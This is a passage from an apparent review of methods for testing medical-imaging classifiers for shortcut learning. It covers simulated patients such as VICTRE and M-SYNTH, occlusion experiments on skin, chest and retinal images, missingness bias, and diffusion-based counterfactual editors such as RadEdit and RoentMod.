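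Researchers can also vary stain in software. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (2026) used simulated changes in stain to test a large set of models that predict microsatellite instability. Their robustness varied widely, and the better-performing models tended, if anything, to be slightly less robust. Developers therefore can't assume that the model with the highest score will be the most robust to another laboratory's stain. The simulated changes cover only standard tissue, because blood, dead tissue and heavy pigment take up stain differently.

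### Three machines and a tank of water

Even machines of the same model leave different traces in their recordings. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied photoacoustic imaging, in which laser pulses make tissue give off sound waves that show how much light it absorbs, and hence where the blood is. They fixed the probes of three machines of one model above a water tank and recorded more than 45,000 frames. The tank was a very simple physical phantom, an object of known composition that stands in for a patient. Water has no disease or anatomy, so differences between the recordings had to come from the equipment or its set-up. The machines differed in sensor noise, in laser energy at each wavelength and in the signal from the membrane at the tip of the probe.

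The team then examined calf images from 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. Each person was imaged on one of two machines. Even after the researchers corrected the visible artefacts, a network identified the source machine with an AUC of 1.0. It still reached 0.98 when given only a 3 mm wide patch of tissue imaged at several wavelengths. The AUC for diagnosing the disease was much lower, at about 0.77.

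To test whether a diagnostic network would use the machine as a shortcut, Bender and colleagues selected training images in which machine and disease had a correlation of 0.5. With equal groups, this means that three quarters of the people imaged on one machine have the disease, compared with one quarter on the other. The network's specificity differed by 50 percentage points between the machines and its sensitivity by 31 points, although the confidence interval for the sensitivity gap just reached zero. Without the correlation, the gaps were 7 and 13 points, and either could be due to chance. Bias was already detectable at a correlation of 0.25, which could easily arise if one of the machines belonged to a hospital with sicker patients.

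Only one machine was used in both the water tests and the patient tests, and the two machines that imaged patients were different hardware versions of the same model. The two also imaged different people, so the patient tests are a stratified comparison, not a repeat-image test. Imaging the same volunteers on both machines would show directly how often the diagnosis changes.

All these experiments change only the appearance, so a model that always answered "benign" would pass them. A model can also be consistent without being accurate, since it can give the same wrong answer for all five scans of a slide. In radiology, repeat imaging is also limited because each extra X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation.

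### Putting the tumour in before the X-ray

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed simulated patients partly for this reason. Its VICTRE trial, which Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018) describe in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, compared ordinary mammograms with tomosynthesis, a method that combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of slices. The researchers proceeded in five steps:

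1. **Build a breast.** A program fills a breast-shaped volume with randomly arranged fat, glands, ducts, blood vessels and ligaments, in cubes 0.05 mm wide.
2. **Compress it.** Engineering software flattens the breast to between 3.5 and 6 cm, as the plates of a mammography machine would.
3. **Insert a lesion, or leave it out.** The lesion is either a star-shaped mass about 5 mm across, 2% denser than glandular tissue, or a cluster of five tiny specks of calcium. The program places it at a randomly chosen site among the small glandular units where cancers commonly begin.
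4. **Take the X-ray.** A second program follows simulated X-rays through the breast to a detector modelled on a Siemens machine, including scatter, blur and electronic noise.
5. **Read the image.** Thirty computational readers, each trained on 100 pairs of images with and without a lesion, score the region where the lesion would be.

The order of the third and fourth steps is useful for a counterfactual test. In the notation of a later FDA paper, D(x) is the digital breast with characteristics x, and I(D(x), y) is the image that a scanner with settings y makes of it. The two images in a disease-changed pair differ only in the part of x that specifies the mass. The images in an appearance-changed pair share the same x but differ in y, for example because one uses a lower radiation dose.

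Simulation is the only design in use that changes the modelled disease before the image forms and leaves the rest of the patient unchanged. Matched patients have different bodies, and image editors, including diffusion-based ones, change how the disease looks in a finished image. In a simulation, the physics of X-ray absorption determines how the mass appears. A small mass behind glandular tissue may barely show, so the test reflects how hard that tumour would be to find.

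### Checking the simulation against women

VICTRE had something to check its results against, because Siemens had already run a human trial of the same machine. That trial included 326 women, each X-rayed with both methods, and 31 radiologists. VICTRE used 2,986 virtual patients. The gain in AUC from tomosynthesis was:

| Lesions | VICTRE | Human trial |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | 0.059 | 0.043 |
| **Masses** | 0.090 | 0.065 |
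| **Calcifications** | 0.027 | −0.047 |

Badano and colleagues call the two trials consistent, which seems fair for the overall result and the masses. They had adjusted the lesions beforehand to make ordinary mammograms about as hard to read as published figures suggested, so the simulated AUC for mammograms was not an independent prediction. But they did not look at tomosynthesis results while developing the models, so the gain from tomosynthesis is a real test of the simulation.

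The two trials agree less well on calcifications. Tomosynthesis helped in the simulation and appeared to hurt in the human trial, and the gap of 0.074 is more than twice its standard error. The human figure is based on only 29 lesions, so it may be wrong. Badano and colleagues also point out that virtual patients do not move, which may have kept the tiny calcifications unrealistically sharp.

The simulation took 1.75 years, compared with four years for the human trial, and used about a third of the resources. However, it tested imaging machines, and its readers were simple statistical detectors that were given the location to check, whereas a diagnostic model has to search the whole image.

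### M-SYNTH and a network trained on real mammograms

In *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset*, Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023) applied the same tools to diagnostic AI. Their dataset, M-SYNTH, contains images of 1,200 digital breasts, 300 at each of four density levels. Half of the breasts contain a star-shaped mass with a radius of 5, 7 or 9 mm and one of three densities. The researchers imaged the breasts at five radiation doses.

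Like radiologists, networks trained and tested on these images found large, dense masses more easily than small, faint ones, and usually did worst in dense breasts. The researchers also trained a network on 410 mammograms from real patients and tested it on the simulated ones. Its scores were lower overall but followed similar trends, which suggests that it responded to simulated and real masses in some of the same ways. The lower scores could be due to a weakness in the network or a lack of realism in the images, and this experiment cannot show which.

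The effect of dose is unclear. The paper's abstract reports that performance dropped as the dose fell, with the best results somewhat below the recommended dose, but its results section reports a minimal effect. Each test set had only 50 images. If half of them contained a mass, the 95% margin of error for an AUC of 0.80 would be about ±0.12, so small effects would be hard to detect.

In M-SYNTH, the breasts with a mass are different breasts from those without one, so the dataset supports comparisons between groups but not between two versions of one patient. An evaluator could use the same software to make true pairs by imaging each breast before and after inserting the mass. Simulation could also vary breast density alone, but the denser breasts in M-SYNTH are also smaller and thinner and receive a different dose. If performance falls from fatty to dense breasts, any of these differences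 could be the cause.

### Tumours nobody modelled

A simulation tests only the anatomy, disease and physics that its designers included. VICTRE used one mass shape and one cluster of calcifications. It left out distortions of the breast's structure and differences between the two breasts, which made up 15% of the lesions in the human trial. The program also inserts the mass after compressing the breast, so a stiff tumour cannot change how the tissue around it flattens. If a model relies on such a change in real patients, the simulation will wrongly make it look insensitive to disease.

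Simulated trials have since begun to model change over time, as in *Longitudinal in silico imaging study comparing digital mammography and digital breast tomosynthesis* (Lago and Badano, 2024). *T-SYNTH* (2025), another collection of synthetic breast images, cites a tumour model designed for such trials. Following one simulated breast as a tumour grows would give an evaluator images of the same patient before and after the disease develops, and would show how large the tumour has to be before a diagnostic model's answer changes. The result would depend on the growth rule, since a tumour that spreads along the ducts looks different from one that expands evenly.

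Neither VICTRE nor M-SYNTH includes benign lesions that look like cancer. Each simulated patient either has a mass or has none, so an AI can pass the test by detecting any star-shaped density, even one that would be a radial scar in a real woman. Adding scars would require modeling how they differ from cancers on an X-ray.

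## Covering up parts of the image

Simulating a patient takes elaborate software, but an evaluator can cover part of an existing X-ray with just a black rectangle. The evaluator hides the region where the disease must be and checks whether the model still "detects" it. With the lungs hidden, an X-ray should contain no evidence of pneumonia, so a model without shortcuts should have an AUC near 0.5. The evaluator can also hide everything except the lungs, which should make little difference to a model that relies on them.

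The test has two versions. Showing covered images to a network trained on whole ones tests what that network uses. Training a new network on covered images tests whether the visible part contains any information about the diagnosis. A high score in the second version shows that the data contain a shortcut, but a network trained on whole images may not use it.

### Hidden moles and hidden lungs

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues trained and tested networks on 2,594 dermatoscope images, covering more of each image in each round. With whole images, the AUC for melanoma was 0.863. Blacking out the lesion lowered it to 0.773, and using a black rectangle to hide the lesion's border as well lowered it to 0.771. In the last round, the rectangle covered about 70% of the image, and the AUC was still 0.711. Completely black images gave 0.5,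 the level expected by chance. The researchers compared these results with an AUC of 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists, who had seen whole images from the same archive, though not the same test set.

In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) looked for the cues responsible. They labelled seven by hand (dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches) and found that each was only weakly correlated with malignancy. The network may combine many weak cues, but they think it more likely picks up differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see.

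Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported detecting the disease on chest X-rays with over 90% accuracy. Most had taken their COVID-19 images from one public collection and the rest from elsewhere. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, put a black square over the centre of each X-ray, hiding most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify which of four collections each X-ray came from. It could tell any two collections apart with an AUC of at least 0.92, and in some cases 0.999.

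They then trained networks to recognise COVID-19 with the lungs still covered, and took the test images without COVID-19 from a collection the network had never seen. The AUC was 0.68, 0.62 or 0.36, depending on the collection. The lowest came from a set of children's X-rays, which looked even less like the "no COVID-19" training images than the COVID-19 images did, so the network tended to score them higher. We would expect this if the network had learned to recognise collections rather than the disease.

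### Five versions of each image

*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough occlusion test so far. The test used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection, and 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from the Chákṣu collection. On the X-rays, the networks had to detect an enlarged heart, pneumonia, pneumothorax, effusion and atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. On the photographs, they had to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. Doctors diagnose it mainly by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the cup, the pale hollow at the disc's centre.

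The researchers made five versions of every image: the full image, the image with the lungs or disc removed along their outline, the image with a box covering them, only the lungs or disc, and only a box containing them. They trained separate networks on each version and tested each network on all five.

On the chest X-rays, networks did well when tested on the same version of the images they had trained on. For effusion, the AUCs were between 0.85 and 0.93. Even with a box over the lungs, the lowest AUC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia. Age, sex and the X-ray view already predict disease to some extent, so chance is too easy a standard. A simple statistical model using only those three had AUCs from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart, and the networks had higher AUCs for every condition.

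Those results show that the data contain shortcuts. Ordinary networks, trained on full images, appear to use them. For all five conditions, these networks did better on X-rays without lungs than on X-rays showing only lungs. For atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia, their scores on the lungs alone were near or below chance.

Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 of the images. In those with the lungs removed, the resident found two of the 35 instances of the five conditions. One of the two was an enlarged heart, which stays visible when only the lungs are removed. The researchers also covered small patches of images and recorded how the output changed, and found that a network used both the heart and a pacemaker to detect an enlarged heart.

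A test on X-rays from another hospital system is less informative. Networks trained with a box over the lungs had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.58, which fits the idea that shortcuts are specific to one dataset. But the test used uncovered images, which were not in these networks' training data, and networks trained on the lungs alone did about as badly (0.53 to 0.60).

The glaucoma results look quite different:

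| Version used for training and testing | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| **Full image** | 0.68 |
| **Disc cut out along its outline** | 0.58 |
| **Box over the disc** | 0.44 |
| **Only the disc** | 0.78 |
| **Only a box containing the disc** | 0.64 |

Hiding the optic disc brings the AUC close to chance, and showing only the disc does not lower it. A network that diagnoses glaucoma from the disc would produce this pattern, so the test gives no sign of a shortcut outside the disc. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the AUC on full images was only 0.68. The test also can't detect a shortcut inside the disc.

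### What the outline gives away

Oddly, removing most of the photograph raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.78, possibly because cutting along the disc's outline makes its size very easy to see. Disc size alone does not indicate glaucoma, but it may correlate with the diagnosis in a particular dataset. To test for this, Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area for only one diagnosis. The AUC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0, so the network was responding strongly to the size of the cut-out.

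Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much a mask can reveal. They studied programs that pick out the pixels a network relies on. A common test of such a program is to delete those pixels, retrain the network and see how far its accuracy falls. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white shapes showing only where pixels were deleted. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, it was right almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

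Their explanation uses mutual information, written I, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the correct category, M the mask and V the image after covering. Then

I(V; C) = I(V; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | V).

The left side determines how well a retrained network can do. The first term on the right is the information the visible pixels add to the mask, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone, and the third is the information the mask would add for someone who has already seen the covered image.

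Suppose the task is to say whether a tumour is in the left or the right lung, each equally likely, and the evaluator blacks out the tumour. The remaining tissue gives no information about the side, so the first term is 0. The position of the black patch gives the answer, which is 1 bit of information, so the second term is 1. The patch is visible in the covered image, so the third term is 0. The total is 1 bit, and a retrained network will be right every time with the tumour hidden. If the patch were impossible to detect, the third term would be 1 and the total would be 0.

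The same thing can happen with skin lesions, because melanomas tend to be larger than moles. Bissoto and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images. With the lesion also blacked out, each image should show almost nothing but a black shape on the same background. The AUC was 0.727 when the shape was the lesion's silhouette and 0.670 when it was a rectangle fitted around the lesion. Much of the original experiment's AUC of 0.773 could therefore have come from the silhouette rather than the surrounding skin.

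Researchers often use software to strip the skull from brain scans before training a network, which leaves the brain on a black background. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) compared 990 scans from patients with Alzheimer's disease with 990 from healthy people of similar age and sex. The AUC was 0.71 on unstripped scans and 0.82 on stripped ones. Reducing the stripped scans to pure black and white, which removes most of the tissue's texture, still gave an AUC of 0.78 to 0.82. The researchers call the brain's contour a shortcut. That is debatable, since Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and the contour may partly show this. But the result shows that stripping can make a shape much easier for a network to use.

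A box of fixed size is the simplest solution. The largest rectangle in the skin experiments was meant to work this way, with sides of at least 250 pixels in a 299-pixel image, but it had to be larger for very large lesions and it followed lesions that were off-centre. On the average background, it gave an AUC of 0.598, so it still leaked some information, though less than the silhouette. Maguolo and Nanni avoided these changes in size and position by putting the same square in the middle of every X-ray. They still worried that the proportions of the image might identify the collection, so they also tried cropping the images and evening out the contrast, which barely lowered the AUCs. A fixed box also covers healthy tissue and context cues along with the disease, and it may miss part of an unusually placed organ.

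Another repair is to make the covered area hard to recognise. Rong and colleagues replaced each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. This fill takes little compute and works well for scattered pixels, but across a whole lung it would probably leave an obvious blur. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the scores still depended on the shape of the mask after this repair. Image generators can fill a large hole with realistic tissue, but they may introduce errors. With any fill, an evaluator can train another network on the masks alone and report its AUC as the baseline.

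### Signs outside the mask

A network may also do well on a covered image because the disease is still visible. For example, cutting out the lung along its edge can leave part of an effusion in view. This is one reason Sourget and colleagues also used boxes.

Glaucoma is a more surprising case. Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, trained networks on 13,551 photographs from a Belgian glaucoma clinic. The AUC was 0.94 with the whole photograph, and still 0.87 with a black circle 60% as wide as the image covering the optic disc and the area around it. On 1,200 photographs from elsewhere, the same circle lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.80.

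The researchers' explanation is that glaucoma thins the layer of nerve fibres that spreads from the disc across the retina. This layer is thickest in the regions that most influenced the network's output. If the researchers are right, the network was using a real sign of the disease, and an evaluator who assumed that all the evidence was in the disc would have wrongly called that sign a shortcut.

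Age may explain part of the result. No patient under 20 in this dataset had glaucoma, compared with 82% of those aged 80 or over, so a network that could estimate age from the retina would do better than chance at predicting glaucoma. The results on outside photographs make a quirk of the Belgian clinic a less likely explanation, but a network could use age in both sets of photographs.

The near-chance scores in *Mask of Truth* may be due to the study having too few photographs for a network to learn the faint signs outside the disc. Hemelings and colleagues had about ten times as many. A score near 0.5 on covered images shows that this network detected no useful signs in the visible area, but it doesn't rule out that such signs exist.

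Evaluators can widen the mask until it covers every known sign, or ask a doctor to read the covered images. A wider mask also hides more of the context cues the test is meant to expose. When Sourget and colleagues gradually enlarged the mask over the lungs, the AUC for most conditions fell sharply only once it covered most of the image. By then it is hard to tell whether the network has lost a sign of disease or a context cue. Expert readings take time, and experts can miss signs too. According to Hemelings and colleagues, doctors can see damage to the nerve-fibre layer in special photographs only after about half the layer has gone. The resident's result of two out of 35 therefore makes hidden signs in the chest X-rays unlikely but does not rule them out.

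### When the black patch changes the answer

Networks trained on whole images have not been exposed to large black patches and can respond to them strangely. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in everyday photographs. A standard network then labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle or a jigsaw puzzle, apparently because of the pattern of squares. Once a quarter of the image was black, the network's answers had little to do with the part still visible.

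The same problem affects medical networks. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that correctly detected a brain tumour but changed its answer to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out, even though the tumour was still visible. An evaluator who had covered the tumour and got the answer "healthy" might have wrongly concluded that the network relied on the tumour.

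The error can also go the other way if black patches push a network towards "disease". The network will then appear to detect every hidden tumour, but it will also flag covered healthy scans. As with the inked moles, the AUC is less affected when all the scores rise together. It can still fall if the patch disrupts the network in other ways, which may be why the ordinary chest networks did so badly on images of the lungs alone. Those images are mostly black, and networks trained on them could diagnose from them. The good scores without lungs are harder to dismiss, since a strange input would not normally help a network rank patients correctly.

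Retraining a network on covered images ensures that it is not tested on a kind of image missing from its training data. Hemelings and colleagues measured the effect of retraining on a second task, estimating the height of the cup relative to the disc. When the largest circle covered part of each image, a retrained network's estimates explained 37% of the variation between eyes, compared with 17% for a network trained only on whole photographs. For detecting glaucoma, retraining raised the AUC by at most 0.03.

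Retraining is slow and requires access to the network. In Rong and colleagues' experiments, checking one program took 3,903 seconds with retraining and 33 seconds without it, using their method of filling in the covered areas. A more basic problem is that retraining produces a different network. If a hospital wants to know whether its own pneumonia detector uses the edges of the X-ray, retraining can show only that some network could use them.

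Some repairs keep the original network. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small tiles, can leave out the hidden tiles, and Jain and colleagues found that this removed most of the problem. Older convolutional networks cannot do this because they need a complete rectangle of pixels. Sridhar and colleagues instead adjust the network's outputs with a simple formula, which they fit on pairs of whole and covered images. This takes little computation and often worked at least as well as retraining, but it requires the network's raw scores, which some commercial models do not provide. They fit the formula to reproduce the network's answer on the whole image, so in a shortcut test it could conceal a real effect of hiding the disease.

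The easiest safeguard is a control edit, which puts a black patch of the same size and shape over a part of the image that should not matter. If that patch changes the network's answer as often as one over the tumour does, the test has measured the network's reaction to black patches.

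## Adding and removing disease with image generators

An image generator can replace a tumour with realistic tissue instead of a black patch, or add disease to an X-ray of a healthy chest. Either edit gives the evaluator two ordinary-looking X-rays that differ in one finding. But the generator was trained on the same kind of hospital records as the diagnostic models, so it may have learned the same correlations.

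### From noise to an X-ray

Most current editors use a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at a time. Training repeats three steps over a large collection of images:

1. Software mixes a real X-ray *x* with random noise *ε* to get √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*. The number *a* ranges from almost 1 (hardly any noise) to almost 0 (hardly any X-ray). At *a* = 0.81, the weights are 0.9 for the X-ray and 0.44 for the noise.
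2. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and a short text about the X-ray, and predicts the noise.
3. An algorithm adjusts the network to bring its prediction closer to the noise that the software really added.

To generate a new image, the software starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, subtracts part of it, and repeats until a clean image remains. To edit an existing X-ray, it adds noise to the image and then removes it, guided by a different text description. Adding more noise allows bigger changes but preserves fewer of the patient's own features.

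The text often has only a weak effect, so most editors amplify it. The network predicts the noise twice, once with the text and once without, and the software combines the two predictions:

*ε*(combined) = *ε*(no text) + *w* · [*ε*(text) − *ε*(no text)].

The bracket is the difference that the text makes, and a weight *w* above 1 exaggerates it.

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays from three public collections. The accompanying texts were lists of findings or summaries from radiologists' reports. The model works on a compressed version of each image, a grid of 64 × 64 cells instead of 512 × 512 pixels.

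### Why the drain disappears with the air

Radiologists commonly describe a normal chest X-ray with the phrase "No acute cardiopulmonary process". Pérez-García and colleagues used this phrase to prompt LANCE, an editing method guided only by text, on an X-ray with a pneumothorax and a chest drain. LANCE removed both. With the same prompt, it also erased the markers that distinguish left from right on X-rays of COVID-19 patients.

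For example, in the invented set of 1,000 X-rays from earlier in the report, a drain appears in 80 of the 100 images with a pneumothorax but in only 10 of the 900 without one. A generator that has learned these frequencies will draw a drain in about one of every 90 images without a pneumothorax. The bracketed term in the formula therefore steers the image away from drains as well as from air, and a large *w* strengthens this effect.

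The generator has learned that drains and collapsed lungs occur together, but not that the collapse is the reason for the drain. If the prompt asks for an X-ray without a drain, the generator could therefore re-expand the lung too, even though removing a drain does not treat a collapsed lung. This weakens the argument that the result is the right answer to Pearl's question, even if it is not a usable test.

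Restricting the edit to one region helps only if the region is right. DiffEdit, another general-purpose method, finds the region automatically by comparing the noise predictions for two texts. Pérez-García and colleagues used the Dice score, a measure of overlap from 0 to 100, to compare its regions with pneumothoraces that people had outlined. DiffEdit scored 18, or 34 when they chose the best settings for each image. Its regions often included the drain. Because DiffEdit changes nothing outside its region, it also left visible seams at the edge.

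### RadEdit's two masks

RadEdit, the team's own method, takes two masks from the evaluator. For a pneumothorax, the edit mask covers the air and the keep mask covers the drain. The procedure has six steps:

1. Add noise to the original X-ray at every level and store each noisy version, along with the small correction that leads from it back to the next cleaner one.
2. Start from the noisiest version and predict the noise with and without the prompt.
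3. Inside the edit mask, combine the two predictions with *w* = 15. Everywhere else, use the prediction without the prompt.
4. Compute the next, less noisy version from this prediction and the stored correction.
5. Inside the keep mask, put back the stored version of the original at that noise level.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise is left.

Because step 5 comes after the edit, the drain remains in the image even where it crosses the pneumothorax. The area outside both masks may change slightly, which lets the generator blend the edit into its surroundings. Each cell of the compressed grid corresponds to 8 × 8 pixels, so the keep mask also preserves a narrow margin around the drain.

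The software then filters out poor edits using a separate network, trained on X-rays and reports, that converts the images and their descriptions into lists of numbers. The software keeps an edit only if the change in the image points in roughly the same direction as the change in the text (a similarity of at least 0.2, where 1 is perfect).

To check whether the masks protect the patient's anatomy, the researchers added fluid to images of healthy lungs and had a network trace the lungs. Its tracings had a Dice score of 95.5 against the reference outlines on the original images, 93.9 after editing with RadEdit and 80.1 after editing with LANCE. So LANCE had moved or reshaped the lungs, while RadEdit had left them almost unchanged.

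Masks work less well for a cue that has no location, such as the contrast typical of one hospital's scanner. They also require someone to outline the disease and the drain on every image, which limits RadEdit to collections that already have such outlines.

### Two classifiers that failed

For the COVID-19 test, Pérez-García and colleagues followed an earlier study by DeGrave and colleagues and deliberately built a biased classifier. All its COVID-19 images came from the BIMCV collection, and all the others came from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. They then used RadEdit to remove the signs of COVID-19 from BIMCV images, with boxes around the signs as the edit mask and everything else as the keep mask. The resulting 2,774 images still looked like BIMCV images but showed no visible disease.

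The pneumothorax classifier was trained on CANDID-PTX, where only 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax. The real test set had 16 such images. RadEdit produced about 630 more by removing the pneumothorax and keeping the drain.

For each disease, the researchers trained a second classifier in a way that made the shortcut less useful. The second COVID-19 classifier learned from BIMCV images with and without the disease, so it could not use the look of the collection to detect the disease. The second pneumothorax classifier learned from another collection and was also trained to outline the air and the drains, much like the better network in Rueckel's follow-up study.

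| Classifier | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| **COVID-19, two collections** | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| **COVID-19, one collection** | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| **Pneumothorax, ordinary training** | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| **Pneumothorax, trained with outlines** | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The correct answer for every edited image is "no disease", so the right-hand column gives specificity. The biased COVID-19 classifier still labelled 94.5% of the images as positive after RadEdit had removed the disease.

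RadEdit could also have caused the collapse by leaving some of the disease behind or by adding artefacts that networks mistake for disease. Either fault should also have hurt the second classifiers, but the second COVID-19 classifier did about as well on edited images as on real ones, and the second pneumothorax classifier lost only 12 points, compared with 75 for the first. Most of the collapse must therefore come from something that affects the biased classifiers much more, and the obvious candidates are the look of the hospital's images and the drain.

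The classifier's predictions in the COVID-19 test are further evidence against artefacts. Pérez-García and colleagues suggest that editing an image from an unfamiliar collection makes it look more like the generator's training images, which included MIMIC-CXR. The biased classifier had learned to associate MIMIC-CXR with the absence of COVID-19, so this drift should have pushed its predictions towards "no disease", but it kept predicting COVID-19.

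The comparison is imperfect because the second pneumothorax classifier differs from the first in design and training data, so an artefact that misleads the first might not affect the second. The second classifier's results on edited images also varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 7 points over five training runs. The researchers attribute its 12-point loss to some remaining reliance on drains, but imperfect edits could also explain it. An evaluator could help separate these explanations with a control edit, passing each X-ray through the same generator with the same masks but a prompt that leaves the pneumothorax in place, and counting how many answers change.

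### RoentMod and the extra heart

*RoentMod* describes an editor that adds findings to normal X-rays without masks. It combines an existing chest X-ray generator with general image-editing software, needs no further training, and takes less than two seconds per image on a good consumer graphics card. The researchers gave it 100 normal X-rays and eight prompts, which produced 800 edited images. Two readers examined 400 each without knowing the prompts. (The paper's results section describes them as a resident and a radiologist, its methods section as two board-certified radiologists.)

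The readers found 93% of the images realistic. The requested finding was present in this share of them:

| Requested finding | Present |
|---|---|
| **Hernia** | 99% |
| **Lung mass** | 99% |
| **Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs)** | 97% |
| **Pleural effusion** | 93% |
| **Enlarged heart** | 92% |
| **Pneumonia** | 89% |
| **Emphysema** | 76% |
| **Lung nodules** | 70% |

The researchers dropped emphysema and nodules from the rest of the study, so the 89% to 99% range in their abstract covers only the other six.

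They then tested four publicly available diagnostic models, each of which scores every finding separately. They added one finding to a normal X-ray and measured how the scores for the other findings changed. Because the models use their scales differently, the researchers converted each score to a percentile among that model's scores for the whole collection. In all four models, adding one finding changed the scores for others. In ElixrB, a large pretrained model, the scores for pneumonia and oedema typically rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. The scores from Ark+, another large model, changed least, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 points.

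The researchers interpret this as shortcut learning, but their reader study suggests a different explanation for part of it. Readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images prompted for oedema, and in 35% to 50% of those prompted for each of the other findings. When a model's enlarged-heart score rises after a request for pneumonia, the model may be correctly detecting an enlarged heart that RoentMod added by mistake. The researchers excluded images with extra findings outside the eight they were studying, but an enlarged heart is one of the eight, so images with that unrequested finding stayed in.

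The study reports median changes, which limits how much of the result could be due to enlarged hearts that the prompt did not ask for. Suppose a perfect model scores 100 images prompted for pneumonia, 40 of which also show an enlarged heart. Its enlarged-heart score will rise sharply for those 40 and hardly move for the other 60, so the median change will be close to zero. Unrequested enlarged hearts can produce a large median rise only if they appear in at least half of the images. They clearly do in the images prompted for oedema, so a higher enlarged-heart score is correct there. It is less clear whether oedema appears in at least half of the images prompted for an enlarged heart. Readers saw it in 46% of them, but they did not agree well on oedema, so the true share could be above half.

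Other responses are harder to justify, because readers rarely found medically unrelated extra findings in the edited images. Adding a lung mass raised Ark+'s score for hernia, and both large models tended to report oedema whichever finding RoentMod had added. These results are fairly good evidence that the models confuse one disease with another, or respond to any sign of illness.

The size of the effect is less certain. A normal X-ray starts near the bottom of the ranking, and for a rare finding such as hernia, most scores may be close to zero. A tiny increase in the score could then move the X-ray up by dozens of percentile points while leaving the score far too low for a diagnosis. Passing an image through the generator may also change the scores by itself. Running the normal X-rays through RoentMod with a prompt for a normal chest would measure that change.

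The researchers also trained a new model on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. Its scores responded much less to unrelated findings, but partly because it had been trained on images from the same editor. Results on real X-rays are more informative. Compared with a model trained only on real images from the same hospital, the AUC for oedema rose from 0.766 to 0.901 on images from that hospital that were not used in training, and from 0.702 to 0.762 on images from Stanford. The AUC for lung masses fell slightly in two of the four collections. The new model also learned a mild shortcut in the opposite direction, treating the presence of one disease as making others less likely, because RoentMod adds only one finding at a time.

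### Newer editors and what each one fixes

*PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) removes medical devices without a mask, which makes it suitable for appearance-changed tests. It adapts a general-purpose image generator to chest X-rays by turning the labels in the CheXpert collection into captions. A user can then remove a pacemaker or a drain by changing "with lots of medical devices" to "without medical devices" in the caption.

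Kumar and colleagues mainly criticize an older kind of editor that changes an image until a classifier changes its answer. If the classifier relies on a medical device visible in the image, such an editor can remove the device and leave the disease. In one of their examples, the classifier called an edited image healthy even though the area affected by a pleural effusion was unchanged.

When removing devices, PRISM changed a classifier's output by 0.845 on average, compared with 0.781 for the older kind of editor, and altered the pixels about a third as much. The comparison of classifier outputs is weak because the researchers used a different classifier for each editor.

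*An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (Min, You and colleagues, 2026) presents InstructX2X, a model designed to limit unwanted changes to the patient. It was trained on pairs of X-rays of the same person taken at different times, with instructions such as adding or removing a finding. The model chooses where to edit by comparing its noise predictions with and without the instruction, then limits the edit to areas where radiologists had marked that disease in other patients. The rest of the image stays fixed, and the user can inspect the chosen region.

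Min and colleagues used other networks to estimate each patient's race and age from the edited X-rays. The race estimates matched patients' self-reported race with an AUC of 0.98 after editing with InstructX2X and 0.80 after editing with RadEdit. The correlation between estimated and true age was 0.83 with InstructX2X and 0.48 with RadEdit. The regional limit contributed little to these scores, since InstructX2X scored 0.96 and 0.82 without it. Training on pairs from the same patient is a more likely cause. The limit also doesn't protect a drain inside the chosen region, so a disease-changed test would still need something like RadEdit's keep mask. The paper's conclusion mentions assessments by radiologists, but its results include none.

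In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) restore parts of the original X-ray both during and after denoising. Their editor runs two denoising processes side by side, one that reconstructs the original and one that follows the editing instruction. At every step, a small trained network sets how much of each to use in each part of the image. At the end, the software pastes the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region.

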